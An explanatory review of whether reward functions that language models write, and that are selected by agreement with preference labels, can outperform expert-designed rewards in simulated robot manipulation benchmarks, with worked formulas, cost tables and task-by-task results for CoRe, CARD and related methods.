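# Whether a Reward Function Selected by Preference Agreement Can Surpass an Expert-Designed Reward in Robotic Manipulation

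## Reward functions, expert rewards and what it means to surpass one

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a formula called the reward function scores every step, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to raise the total score. In robotic manipulation, the part of robotics that deals with grasping, pushing and inserting objects, human specialists usually write the reward function, and the work is slow. Since 2023 several research groups have given the job to large language models. In one version, the model writes a handful of candidate rewards, and the method keeps the one whose scores agree best with judgements about which of two pieces of robot behaviour is better. On some tasks a robot trained on the selected reward does better than one trained on the specialists' formula.

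### Sweeping a cube into a hole

*Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of 50 simulated tabletop tasks for a single robot arm. One task, sweeping a small cube into a hole, is simple enough to follow step by step.

At every time step the simulator gives the learner a *state*, here a list of 39 numbers giving the hand's position, how far the gripper is open, the cube's position and orientation, the same measurements from the previous step, and the position of the hole. The learner responds with an *action* of four numbers between −1 and 1. Three move the hand, and the fourth sets the torque on the gripper's fingers. The *policy* is the learned rule that turns states into actions, here a small neural network. One attempt, called an *episode*, lasts 500 steps. The record of an episode is a *trajectory*, and a short piece of a trajectory is a *segment*.

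The reward function assigns a number to each step. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of the rewards over the episode with later ones discounted, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is the discount factor. Yu and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one.

The obvious reward for sweeping is 1 when the cube is in the hole and 0 otherwise. This is a *sparse reward*. It states the goal exactly and teaches it badly, because an untrained arm waving about at random hardly ever knocks the cube in. Nearly every attempt earns zero, and the algorithm cannot tell a near miss from a hopeless one. A *dense reward* gives graded credit at every step. The simplest one for this task adds up two distances:

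r = −d(hand, cube) − d(cube, hole)

Suppose the hand starts 20 cm from the cube and the cube 30 cm from the hole. With distances in metres, the reward at the first step is −0.50. Bringing the hand up to the cube raises it to −0.30, and then each centimetre the cube is swept towards the hole adds 0.01 until the cube is in. Adding graded credit like this is called *reward shaping*, and it can make a great difference. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) trained the same algorithm on Meta-World's sparse reward and on its dense one. The success rate for sweeping was 60 per cent with the sparse reward and 98 per cent with the dense one. For pushing a peg into a hole, it was 0 per cent with the sparse reward and 100 per cent with the dense one. Each figure is an average over only three runs.

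Rewards in actual use elaborate on the same two distances. GPT-4.1 mini, the language model that wrote rewards for Ni and colleagues, produced this one for sweeping:

r = [exp(−d(cube, hole) / 0.5) − 0.5] + [exp(−d(hand, cube) / 1.0) − 0.5]

The exponentials keep the total between −1 and 1 and make a centimetre of progress increase the reward more near the target than far from it. Meta-World's own dense reward gives 10 per step once the cube is within 5 cm of the target. Until then it gives at most 4: up to 2 for how well the gripper's fingers enclose the cube, and up to 2 more for enclosing it while it is near the target. A robot could instead sweep the cube along with the back of its hand, but it would receive less reward on the way.

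### Who writes the expert reward

Meta-World's formula is an *expert reward*, a dense reward written by human specialists, usually the people who built the benchmark. Yu and colleagues wrote theirs because they wanted to study robots that learn many tasks at once, and for that, existing algorithms had to be able to learn each task on its own.

McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Meta-World+* how the rewards were developed. The first set, V1, was adapted from a single reward for picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, which scripted the motion: open the gripper above the object, descend, close, rise high enough to clear any wall, travel to the goal, and lower. For other tasks, the designers removed the steps a task did not need. The resulting rewards worked reasonably well on some tasks, but on others no amount of training produced a policy that often succeeded.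 For the second set, V2, the designers wrote 50 mostly separate rewards and could keep adding terms to any of them until PPO, a standard learning algorithm, performed as well as they wanted. PPO eventually succeeded in roughly 90 per cent of attempts on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. An expert reward developed this way is a training aid tuned until it was good enough for a particular algorithm, and nobody claimed it was the best possible reward.

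Three other benchmarks recur in this literature, each with its own dense rewards. ManiSkill covers tabletop manipulation with realistic physics, from picking up cubes to plugging in a charger. SoftGym covers materials that bend or flow, such as cloth, rope and water. In HumanoidBench, a simulated humanoid uses its whole body to push packages or open doors. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) tested machine-written rewards on four HumanoidBench tasks and twelve ManiSkill tasks.

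Papers use different names for the expert reward. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), in which a language model writes rewards from a task description, calls it the "oracle" and in one place the "ground truth". *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), in which a language model writes and revises rewards over several rounds, calls it "Human" and explains that the people who wrote it were active researchers who had designed the tasks.

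| Work | Manipulation tasks | Expert reward | Sparse reward | Measure of the finished policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Meta-World, ManiSkill2 | Oracle | none | success rate, speed of learning |
| Ma and colleagues | 20 two-handed tasks | Human | Sparse | success rate |
| Ni and colleagues | Meta-World, SoftGym | Env Dense | Env Sparse | success rate; on SoftGym, episode return |
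| Lee and colleagues | ManiSkill, HumanoidBench | Human Dense | Human Sparse | success rate, match with the instruction |

Calling the expert reward an "oracle" is partly justified, because it can read exact positions from the simulator and comes from people who knew what the task was meant to be. But the word also suggests an answer key, which the history of V1 and V2 hardly supports. Xie and colleagues adjusted the settings of the learning algorithm until the oracle gave its best results, then kept those settings for the machine-written rewards. Ma and colleagues likewise used settings that suited the human rewards. A machine-written reward that wins under these conditions does so despite settings that favor the expert reward.

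### How another reward can beat it

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, observe that reward functions "determine the problem the learning agent is trying to solve". Taken literally, this seems to rule out surpassing an expert reward. If the expert reward defined the sweeping task, the policy with the highest return under that reward would be the best sweeper by definition, and training on a different reward could at best produce an equally good one.

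The expert reward does not define the task, however. Yu and colleagues gave every task a separate *success metric* because reward values do not directly show how successful a policy is. The metric typically checks whether the object has come within a small distance of its goal, such as 5 cm. Researchers train policies with the reward, then compare them by the share of episodes that pass this check.

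Return and success can rank policies in opposite orders, as the simple two-distance reward shows. One robot might take 50 steps to sweep the cube to a point 6 cm from the hole, then stop there with its hand against the cube. Its undiscounted return over 500 steps would be about −41. Another might stand idle for 200 steps, then sweep the cube into the hole during the next 50, for a return of about −112. The first robot fails but gets a much higher return than the second, which succeeds. The optimal policy under this reward would put the cube in the hole quickly, but training often stops short of that policy, and among imperfect policies a higher return doesn't guarantee success.

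One expert-designed reward has already surpassed another in this sense. McLean and colleagues trained the same algorithms on V1 and V2, changing only the reward, and compared success rates on a set of ten tasks. Soft modularization rose from 71.4 per cent on V1 to 84.9 on V2, and PaCo rose from 26.2 to 73.6. The comparison is unusual because each policy had to learn all ten tasks together and V1's rewards differ greatly in scale from task to task. McLean and colleagues think that V2's more even scale explains most of the gain.

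The reward and the success metric are both stand-ins for what the designer wanted, though the success metric is usually closer to it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating a written reward as an observation about the designer's true aim, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) makes a related distinction between a designer, who has preferences over policies, and a separate agent that learns from the reward. The success metric in Meta-World's hammer task measures how far the nail has gone into the block, and Ni and colleagues found policies that drove the nail in with the hammer's handle. This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring highly without doing what the designer intended.

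### The reward design problem

Singh and colleagues formalized the distinction between the reward an agent learns from and the measure used to evaluate the agent. They start with a given learning agent, a set of possible reward functions, and a range of environments. For each reward function and environment, the agent produces a history of everything it does over its lifetime as it learns, and a fitness function scores that history. The optimal reward function is the one that gives the highest expected fitness, and it need not resemble the fitness function.

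Singh and colleagues placed a simulated agent in a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gained one point of fitness for each step on which it was not hungry. Drinking earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and many produced more fitness than any reward based on fitness alone. All of these penalized thirst, and the best penalty was small, 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. With larger penalties, agents drank a lot and ate too little.

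The experiment used a toy world, and searching through every option would be infeasible for a robot arm. The losing rewards gave reward for exactly what the success metric counted, but they still lost because the agent had a limited lifetime in which to learn. A different reward can therefore win either because the original reward doesn't match the success metric or because the learner is limited.

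Later work restates the problem for trained policies. In the version of Lee and colleagues, E is the environment, R a reward function, L the learning algorithm and I an instruction that describes the intended behaviour. L(E, R) is then the policy that comes out of training, and S is a measure of how well that policy fits the instruction. The task is to find

R* ∈ arg max S(L(E, R), I), taken over all available rewards R.

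Ma and colleagues give nearly the same definition without the instruction, and add that the designer may know the yardstick only by submitting policies and receiving scores. Both versions score the final policy, however long it took to learn. This matters for comparisons because the original definition, from Singh and colleagues, scores the agent's whole lifetime, so poor early performance lowers a slow learner's score.

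The formula takes a maximum over a set of rewards. If that set includes the expert reward, the best reward in it scores at least as well as the expert's. The open questions are whether a method can find a better one and how much better it is. The score also depends on the learning algorithm, and a reward that is best for one algorithm and amount of training need not be best for another. "Better than the expert reward" therefore means better with a particular learner, on a particular task, by a particular measure. Computing S for a single candidate takes a full training run, which Lee and colleagues list among the limitations of their method. Ranking candidates by their agreement with preference labels, which are judgements of which of two trajectories or segments is better, avoids most of that computation.

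### Three meanings of "surpass"

In the simplest sense, a new reward surpasses an expert's if the policy trained on it ends with a higher success rate. That comparison still depends on how the policies are scored. For example, Ma and colleagues train five times on each final reward, take the best score among ten saved versions of the policy from each run, and average those five maxima. A policy that gets worse after its peak is therefore still scored at its peak.

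A second claim is that the robot learns faster, reaching a given success rate after fewer steps of practice. Faster learning is useful even when both rewards lead to the same final performance, since practice takes computing time, but it does not show that the finished policy is better. Xie and colleagues report that their generated rewards outperformed the oracle on 4 of 17 manipulation tasks, a count that combines the two claims. They cite faster learning for opening a cabinet door and pressing a handle, and a higher success rate for picking up a cube and opening a drawer.

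The third claim is that a reward produces behaviour closer to what the designer intended, a difference that a success check may miss entirely. Lee and colleagues asked a simulated humanoid to walk up to a package and push it to a target. Training on a reward from Eureka produced a robot that threw the package there, and the benchmark counted this as success. To measure the difference, they showed videos of each policy to a vision-language model, which takes in images or video together with text, and had it rate from 1 to 5 how well the behaviour matched the instruction. Evidence for this third claim is only as trustworthy as the judge, and a reward can do better on this measure but worse on the first. Across the four humanoid tasks, rewards from Lee and colleagues' method led to better-rated behaviour than Eureka's but a slightly lower success rate.

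## How preference agreement selects a reward function

Preference agreement is a way to evaluate a reward function without training a policy on it. It requires recorded behaviour, preference labels on pairs drawn from the recordings, and at least one candidate reward function written as code. A computer runs the code on the recordings to calculate the total reward for each piece of behaviour. A candidate agrees with a label if it gives the preferred piece in the pair a higher total reward.

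Two systems for robot arms use preference agreement differently. CoRe, by Ni and colleagues, keeps the best of four candidate reward functions and repeats this selection several times during training. CARD, which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, checks one candidate at a time and trains a policy only if the candidate passes.

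### Scoring a candidate on labelled pairs

CoRe stores its labels as triples (σ⁰, σ¹, y). The two σ's are segments of equal length, 20 steps each on Meta-World. The label y is a pair of numbers: (1, 0) if σ⁰ is better, (0, 1) if σ¹ is better, and (0.5, 0.5) if neither is. Write R(σ) for the sum of a candidate's rewards over the steps of a segment. The candidate's score on the set of labels D is then

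F_p = average over D of { y(0) · 1(R(σ⁰) > R(σ¹)) + y(1) · 1(R(σ¹) > R(σ⁰)) }

where 1(…) equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. CoRe keeps the candidate with the highest F_p.

For example, a set of ten labelled pairs might include two ties. One candidate orders 7 of the 8 decided pairs correctly. It must rank one segment above the other on each tie, and either order earns half a point, so its score is (7 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 10 = 0.8. A second candidate that orders 6 of the 8 correctly scores 0.7, and a perfect candidate scores 0.9. The ties do not change the order of these candidates, but they narrow the gap between the first two from 12.5 percentage points on the decided pairs to 10 on all ten.

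A candidate gets no credit under the formula when it assigns both segments exactly the same total. Sparse rewards therefore score zero on a pair of unfinished attempts, where random guessing would score half on average. This biases selection towards dense rewards, whether or not they are good. The scale of a reward doesn't matter, so multiplying every reward by 100 leaves F_p unchanged.

### Writing, choosing and replacing rewards in CoRe

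GPT-4.1 mini writes the candidate reward functions. Its prompt contains a one-line description of the task (for sweeping, "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole"), an explanation of the numbers in the state and the action, and the inputs and outputs of the function it must write. Eureka's prompt also includes the simulator's source code. Ni and colleagues leave the code out because CoRe has another component that can learn what the written formula misses. They call the written formula the *formal reward*. It must stay between −1 and 1 and return its parts separately, such as one for the cube's distance from the hole and another for the hand's distance from the cube.

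From the second round on, the prompt also contains the current reward and a record of how training under it went. If the task scores have stayed near zero, the language model must rewrite the whole reward. If one part of the reward has hardly changed during training, the model should rescale it, rewrite it or drop it. The preference labels choose among the candidates, but the policy's task scores still influence which candidates the model writes, so a good result for CoRe cannot be credited to the labels alone.

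On Meta-World the whole procedure runs as follows.

1. Before training proper, CoRe searches for an initial formal reward by task completion, because no labels exist yet.
2. The policy practises in the simulator, and CoRe stores every step, including a camera image.
3. Every 4,000 steps, CoRe draws 20 random pairs of segments from the store, and a vision-language model (VLM), Gemini 2.0 Flash, labels them. Labelling stops at 500 pairs.
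4. Every 25,000 steps, GPT-4.1 mini writes four new candidates, and the one with the highest F_p becomes the formal reward.
5. CoRe recalculates the reward of every stored step, and practice continues with the same policy.

Ni and colleagues run five searches of four candidates each but do not say whether the initial search, described in an appendix, is one of the five. The initial search matters because it selects the reward under which the robot first practises, and so affects the behaviour that the VLM first sees. It uses the older method of judging a reward by what its policy achieves.

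The schedule also limits the evidence behind each choice. By step 25,000, six labelling sessions have produced 120 labels, so a lead of two percentage points amounts to two or three pairs. The labels run out around step 100,000, and five searches at this interval end by step 125,000 at the latest. Training lasts for 500,000 steps, so every choice of formal reward depends on how the robot behaved in roughly the first quarter of its training.

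The selection rule, as Ni and colleagues write it, takes the maximum over only the four new candidates. The prompt includes the previous reward as something to improve on, but the rule does not compare it with the candidates. If all four agreed with the labels less well than the previous reward did, the best of them would still replace it. Including the previous reward in the comparison would take very little extra work and would prevent this, at least as measured by the current labels.

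CoRe has to recalculate its stored rewards when the reward function changes because its learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), learns from both new and old steps, which it draws from a *replay buffer*. Suppose the hand is at the cube and the cube is 30 cm from the hole. The simple two-distance reward gives this step −0.30, and GPT-4.1 mini's exponential formula gives it about 0.55. If the buffer held both numbers, SAC would treat the newer experience as better even though only the formula had changed. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains a traffic controller on a language model's preferences, relabels its buffer for the same reason. After relabelling, CoRe can continue training the same policy, whereas Eureka has to train a policy for each candidate before it can compare them.

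### The residual reward

The robot's policy learns from the sum of the formal reward and a *residual reward*, which a neural network computes from the camera image. CoRe trains this network on the same VLM labels it uses to select the formal reward.

Selection and fitting use the labels in different ways. Selection takes four finished formulas and discards three. Fitting adjusts the network's many internal numbers until its totals reproduce the labels as well as possible. The standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference in totals into a probability:

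P(σ¹ better than σ⁰) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(σ¹) − R(σ⁰)))

Equal totals give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training penalises the network for assigning a low probability to the VLM's label.

A label on a whole segment does not show which moments in it were good, so Ni and colleagues also have the VLM estimate how complete the task is in each frame. In one pair from the sweeping task, the cube in clip A moved to the edge of the hole and then into it, and the VLM scored the three frames 0.3, 0.6 and 1. In clip B the cube did not move, and the VLM scored every frame 0.3. CoRe converts such scores into weights that add up to 1, which for the three frames of A would be about 0.23, 0.31 and 0.46. An extra term in the training loss penalizes the network when the rewards it predicts across the segment depart from those proportions. The VLM's scores are too noisy to use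 directly as rewards, so they only adjust a network trained mainly to predict the labels.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) had already combined a prior reward with one learned from preferences. In one of its experiments, a language model wrote the prior, which then stayed fixed. For a simulated walker, the language model chose sensible terms (speed, upright posture and height), but its formula penalised walking faster than 1 metre per second, which the task allows. CoRe can replace such a formula in the next round if the preference labels reveal the fault.

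The reward selected by preference agreement differs somewhat from the reward that trains the policy. F_p scores the formal reward by itself, but the robot learns from the sum of the formal reward and the residual, and Ni and colleagues clip each to between −0.5 and 0.5 before adding them. With the hand at the cube, the sweeping formula passes 0.5 while the cube is still about 35 cm from the hole. If the clipping is literal and not a rescaling, the formula gives the same reward for the rest of the sweep, and only the residual can guide the cube in. The unclipped formula might still have ordered the labelled pairs very well. Because the robot learns from the sum, CoRe's success rates measure the combined effect of both rewards, and only its tests of the formal reward alone measure the effect of selection.

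### CARD's check before training

CARD has a Coder, a language model that writes the reward and makes sure the code runs, and an Evaluator, which turns training results into feedback for the next draft. After a policy is trained, the Evaluator has recordings of 100 whole episodes per iteration, each of which the simulator has marked as a success or a failure. CARD gets all its preference labels from these marks by treating any success as better than any failure.

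Sun, Liu and colleagues call the check Trajectory Preference Evaluation. A reward is *order-preserving* if, for every successful trajectory τ⁺ and every failed trajectory τ⁻,

(1/|τ⁺|) · Σ r over τ⁺ > (1/|τ⁻|) · Σ r over τ⁻

where |τ| is the number of steps in the trajectory. In words, each success must earn more per step than each failure. The passing threshold is 0.8, so a candidate can get some of the pairs wrong. If the robot succeeded in 50 episodes out of 100, there would be 2,500 pairs, and a candidate could misorder 500 of them and still pass.

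CoRe can add up rewards without dividing by the number of steps because its segments all have the same length. Whole episodes often differ in length, since many simulators stop when the robot succeeds. Suppose one robot succeeds in 40 steps with a total reward of 60, and another fails after 200 steps with a total of 200. The failure has the higher total, but the success is correctly ranked higher by average reward per step, at 1.5 versus 1.0.

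The correction is sound if the episode would have kept giving a reward of 1.5 per step after the success, as in a benchmark with fixed-length episodes, because the recording then just stops early. But if training episodes end at success, the robot learns to maximize total reward, not the average per step. With rewards spread evenly across steps and discounted at 0.99, the total is about 50 for the success and about 87 for the failure. A robot trained on this reward would get a higher total by stalling, and the per-step check would not have caught the problem.

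The check can also reject a usable reward. In the previous section's example, one sweeping robot stopped with the cube 6 cm from the hole, while the other idled for 200 steps and then succeeded. Over 500 steps, the simple two-distance reward averaged about −0.08 per step for the failure and about −0.22 for the success. This pair therefore counts against the reward, even though the best policy under it would sweep the cube in quickly. One slow success has little effect among 2,500 pairs, but if most of the successes came late in their episodes, they could lead the check to reject the reward.

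When a candidate fails, CARD skips training, gives the language model feedback about the misordered preferences, and asks for a new version. This happened to one of the rewards written for ManiSkill's Lift Cube task. When a candidate passes, CARD uses it in a training run, and the results inform the next revision.

The preference check decides only which candidate rewards go on to training. It does not rank them, so a candidate that scores 0.82 gets the same training run as one that scores 0.99. *PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with the same first author, describes CARD, Eureka and similar methods as generally relying on task success rates to choose among trained rewards. So where CARD's rewards do better than an expert's, preference agreement has saved effort by filtering out bad candidates, but the final selection was based on measured success.

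### Where the labels come from

Success flags are the easiest labels to obtain, because the simulator already produces them, and they are as reliable as the success check itself. However, they cannot rank two failures or two successes. If a robot has never inserted the peg, all its attempts are failures, so the flags provide no preferences for selecting a reward function when the robot most needs a better one.

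People can compare any two attempts, including two bad ones. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, built a score for this purpose, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It uses a standard measure of rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person order the same way, and Q is the number they order oppositely. X₀ counts pairs that only the reward ties, and Y₀ counts pairs that only the person ties. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1. On the ten pairs used above, the candidate with 7 correct gets 6/√80, or 0.67, and the candidate with 6 correct gets 0.45, so the coefficient selects the same candidate as F_p. The two scores differ when a reward ties a pair that the person has ordered. F_p penalizes that tie as much as a reversal, whereas the coefficient penalizes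 it less.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who chose between reward functions for the hungry-and-thirsty grid world of Singh, Lewis and Barto. The practitioners picked rewards that trained good policies 41 per cent more often when they saw the coefficient than when they saw the reward functions alone. This is direct evidence that agreement with preferences helps people choose rewards, but it comes from few people and a toy problem very different from robotic manipulation. *REvolve* uses human feedback to guide a language model's search for rewards in driving, humanoid walking and dexterous manipulation, where good behaviour is hard to express as a formula.

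CoRe uses a VLM to label preferences because human labeling takes a lot of effort. For each label, Gemini receives eight images: three frames from each clip, one of the starting position and one of the finished task. It first describes how each frame differs from the start and the goal, then in a second query names the better clip or declines to choose. In a test by Ni and colleagues, it expressed no preference on about a third of video pairs, and some of its other answers were wrong. They exclude pairs that the VLM calls incomparable from the residual's training but do not specify whether those pairs count in F_p. If a third of the stored labels were ties, the highest score any candidate could reach would be about 0.83. *SPEAR* (2026) also lets its VLM abstain when neither clip shows clear progress or the evidence is weak.

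The choice of VLM matters. When Ni and colleagues replaced Gemini with Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller open model, success at sweeping fell from 97.3 to 84.0 per cent. Another open model, Video-LLaVA-7B, produced labels too unreliable to use.

The instructions given to the VLM also affect which reward function is selected. CoRe's prompt tells the VLM to prefer the clip whose last frame is closer to the finished task, wherever the clip began. Suppose that in clip A the cube sits 5 cm from the hole for 20 steps, and in clip B the robot sweeps it from 30 cm away to 20 cm, also over 20 steps. By this rule, A is better. A reward equal to minus the cube's distance from the hole in metres also ranks A higher, with totals of −1 for A and about −5 for B. A reward for each centimetre of progress ranks B higher, because the cube doesn't move in A.

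Yet rewarding progress in this way can be harmless. It is a form of *potential-based shaping*, which adds the change in a function of the state to an existing reward without changing the optimal policy. Muslimani and colleagues prove that such shaping also preserves preference orderings if the trajectories start from the same distribution of states. Segments cut at random from the middle of episodes do not meet that condition, so where they begin can cause F_p to give different scores to two rewards that define the same task.

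A single good demonstration can replace all of these judges. PROF is for settings where the robot must learn from a fixed set of recordings, without practising. It assumes that a good reward should give the expert's trajectory a return at least as high as any other recording's, and higher than that of copies of it with random noise added. Each candidate's score is the average of two shares: the share of recordings whose return does not exceed the expert's, within a small tolerance, and the share of noisy copies whose return is lower than the expert's. If 95 per cent of the recordings and 80 per cent of the copies meet these conditions, the score is 0.875.

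PROF also chooses among many programs. A language model writes five candidates, then five more in each of one or two rounds of revision, and PROF selects the one with the highest agreement score without training any policies. Sun, Lyu and colleagues found that revising beyond one round made the trained policies worse on walking and running tasks, as did revising beyond two rounds on maze and simulated-hand tasks. Because PROF keeps all earlier candidates, the best agreement score rose or stayed level while the policies got worse. The demonstration used to judge the candidates was the recording with the highest return under the benchmark's own reward, so PROF's selection depended on the reward it was meant to replace.

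Language models can also judge trajectories without looking at images. *R* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write several small programs that compare trajectories, and keeps only the labels on which the programs' votes give high confidence. It then uses those labels to tune the numbers in a reward's code, whereas CoRe uses labels to choose between pieces of code.

### What selection costs

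Muslimani and colleagues list several objections to judging a reward by training a policy on it. The training takes a lot of computation, and relying on it can lead designers to fit the reward to one algorithm and one environment, which is close to how Meta-World's second set of expert rewards came about. The method also measures only the finished policy, which is wrong for a robot that has to perform while it learns. Scoring candidates against labels, by contrast, takes very little computation. Scoring four candidates on 500 pairs of 20-step segments requires 80,000 evaluations of a short formula.

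The labels add cost, however. Ni and colleagues measured the average cost of a full run over their ten tasks. The table below includes RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that trains a neural reward on a VLM's comparisons of single images.

| Method | Hours | Model fees | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with a ready-made reward | 0.97 | none | none |
| Eureka | 1.87 | $0.03 | 0.03 |
| CoRe | 2.15 | $0.37 | 2.00 |
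| Text2Reward | 5.73 | $0.02 | 0.03 |
| RL-VLM-F | 6.72 | $0.79 | 5.50 |

CoRe is much cheaper than RL-VLM-F, mainly because it uses 500 labels on a Meta-World task, compared with 5,000 for RL-VLM-F. CoRe was supposed to save the training runs that Eureka requires, but it took slightly longer than Eureka and cost twelve times as much in fees.

The hours column suggests why. One full SAC run takes about an hour, so fully training twenty candidates one after another would take more than nineteen hours. Eureka's whole search and final training took less than two, so its trial runs must have been short or run in parallel. CoRe's settings allow 19,000 steps for finding the initial reward and 500,000 for training. If each of twenty candidates got a 19,000-step trial, the trials would total 380,000 steps, less than one full run. Preference agreement saves a great deal only where a short trial cannot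 show whether a reward works, or where training is slow or dangerous, as it can be on a physical robot.

Nearly all of CoRe's fees go to the VLM. On the hammer task, Ni and colleagues report that the formal part cost 6 cents and the residual part 31. The 6 cents apparently cover only writing the code, since F_p also needs labels. GPT-5.4 cost nine times as much as GPT-4.1 mini but raised success with the formal reward alone only from 54.0 to 54.7 per cent. A newer Gemini model raised success with the residual alone by more, from 49.3 to 62.6 per cent, at six times the price.

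CARD also saves tokens. Success flags require none, and the language model writes one reward function at a time, whereas Eureka requests a batch. The amount of training the preference check saves depends on how many drafts it rejects, because each draft that passes still gets a full training run.

Recording behaviour also takes effort, though this matters little for both systems because the robot is practising in simulation anyway. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes a method that needs no recordings. A language model proposes a few measurable features of the task, the method makes up trajectories by drawing a random total for each feature, and a labeller says which of two is preferable. The method then fits a weight to each feature. The resulting rewards were closer to the true reward than those a language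 model wrote directly. The tests covered pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway driving, where a few totals can summarise an outcome. It is unclear whether they can also summarise a hand closing on a peg.

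## Results task by task against the expert reward

Ni and colleagues compared CoRe with the benchmarks' dense rewards on ten simulated tasks, and Sun, Liu and colleagues did the same for CARD on twelve. CoRe outperformed the expert reward on two tasks, and CARD did so on three. Most of the other results were ties or narrow losses. The wins need a close look because both systems do more than select a reward by preference agreement, and some of the margins are tiny.

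### CoRe's ten tasks

Seven of the tasks come from Meta-World and three from SoftGym. Every method used soft actor-critic with the same settings. Training lasted 500,000 steps on Meta-World, 100,000 on the rope and water tasks, and 15,000 on the cloth task. Each score is the average of three training runs with different random seeds.

The table shows success rates in per cent for Meta-World and return per episode for SoftGym. Higher is better for both. "Selected code" is the formal reward alone, after the last reported round of selection by preference agreement, and "residual" is the reward network alone.

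| Task | Expert reward | Sparse reward | Full CoRe | Selected code | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Sweep Into | 98.0 | 60.0 | 97.3 | 93.3 | 94.0 |
| Drawer Open | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.7 |
| Button Press | 100.0 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 59.3 | 8.7 |
| Dial Turn | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 89.0 | 36.0 |
| Hammer | 97.3 | 60.7 | 98.0 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
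| Peg Insert | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 |
| *Meta-World average* | 99.3 | 69.6 | 99.0 | 83.4 | 59.0 |
| Fold Cloth | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.32 | −0.14 |
| Straighten Rope | 18.1 | 18.6 | 20.6 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
| Pass Water | −18.3 | −67.9 | −30.0 | −35.8 | −33.2 |

Full CoRe beat the expert reward on Hammer and Straighten Rope, tied with it on four tasks and lost on four.

The Meta-World tasks left almost no room to beat the expert reward. It produced perfect policies on five of the seven, where another reward could only tie, and fell short by 2.0 points on Sweep Into and 2.7 on Hammer. A reward that produced perfect policies on all seven would have averaged 100 against the expert's 99.3. Ni and colleagues also changed the starting state so that the robot's hand begins closer to the objects, which probably made the tasks easier and may help explain why even the sparse reward reached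 100 per cent on three of them. These seven tasks can show that an automatic method matches the expert where a sparse reward fails, as CoRe did on Peg Insert, but they can't show much about whether it can surpass the expert.

CoRe's lead on Hammer appears to come from a single test episode. Every Meta-World score in the main comparison is a multiple of 1/150, to the nearest tenth of a per cent, which is what three runs of 50 test episodes each would produce. If the scores were calculated this way, CoRe succeeded in 147 episodes and the expert's policies in 146. CoRe would also have lost by one episode on Sweep Into and by three on Dial Turn. In an appendix on stronger language models, Ni and colleagues give CoRe's Hammer score as 97.3, the same as the expert's. They also give the sparse reward's Hammer score as 66.7 per cent in their discussion but 60.7 in their results table, a discrepancy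 larger than CoRe's 0.7-point lead.

The Hammer result also depends on the quality of the VLM's labels. With Qwen3-VL-8B in place of Gemini, CoRe's success rate fell to 88.7 per cent. When Ni and colleagues added a red cube that moved at random, the success rate fell to 96 per cent on Hammer and from 97.3 to 91.7 per cent on Sweep Into. Neither change can affect the expert reward, which uses no images or labels.

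Success rates also do not measure how the robots hammered. Ni and colleagues attribute the sparse reward's score to striking with the handle, but they do not report how often the policies trained with CoRe or the expert reward did the same. A one-episode difference in success is not evidence that CoRe produced better hammering than the expert reward, though it may well have.

CoRe has a stronger claim on Hammer when the measure is learning speed, counted in steps of practice. Its policies learned faster than the expert's on Hammer and Sweep Into, and slightly slower on Soccer and Drawer Open. But an average CoRe run took more than twice as many hours as training on a ready-made reward, so the researcher probably waited longer even on the two tasks where the robot needed less practice.

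### What selection achieved without the residual

Without CoRe's later steps, the code that agreed best with its preference labels did much worse than the expert reward. It tied on Soccer and Drawer Open, won only on Straighten Rope, and lost on the other seven tasks, by more than 40 points on Hammer and Button Press.

The residual alone did even worse on Meta-World, yet the combination reached 100 per cent on Button Press, where the parts scored 59.3 and 8.7 separately. Subtracting one column from another doesn't give each part's contribution, because the robot practises differently under each version of CoRe, which therefore collects different segments and labels and may select a different formula. The formal reward in a successful full run could be better than the one that scored 54.0 on Hammer by itself, because the residual may have led the robot to behaviour that made the labels more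 informative.

Ni and colleagues also report how the selected code improved over successive rounds. Round 0 is presumably the initial reward, which CoRe chose by task completion. The last column of the next table shows their results for Eureka, which selects by task completion throughout. Both methods used GPT-4.1 mini and ran five searches of four candidates.

| Task | Code, round 0 | Code, round 2 | Code, round 4 | Eureka |
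|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Sweep Into | 36.0 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 86.0 |
| Drawer Open | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Button Press | 17.3 | 34.7 | 59.3 | 66.7 |
| Dial Turn | 34.7 | 79.3 | 89.0 | 76.0 |
| Hammer | 34.4 | 37.3 | 54.0 | 33.3 |
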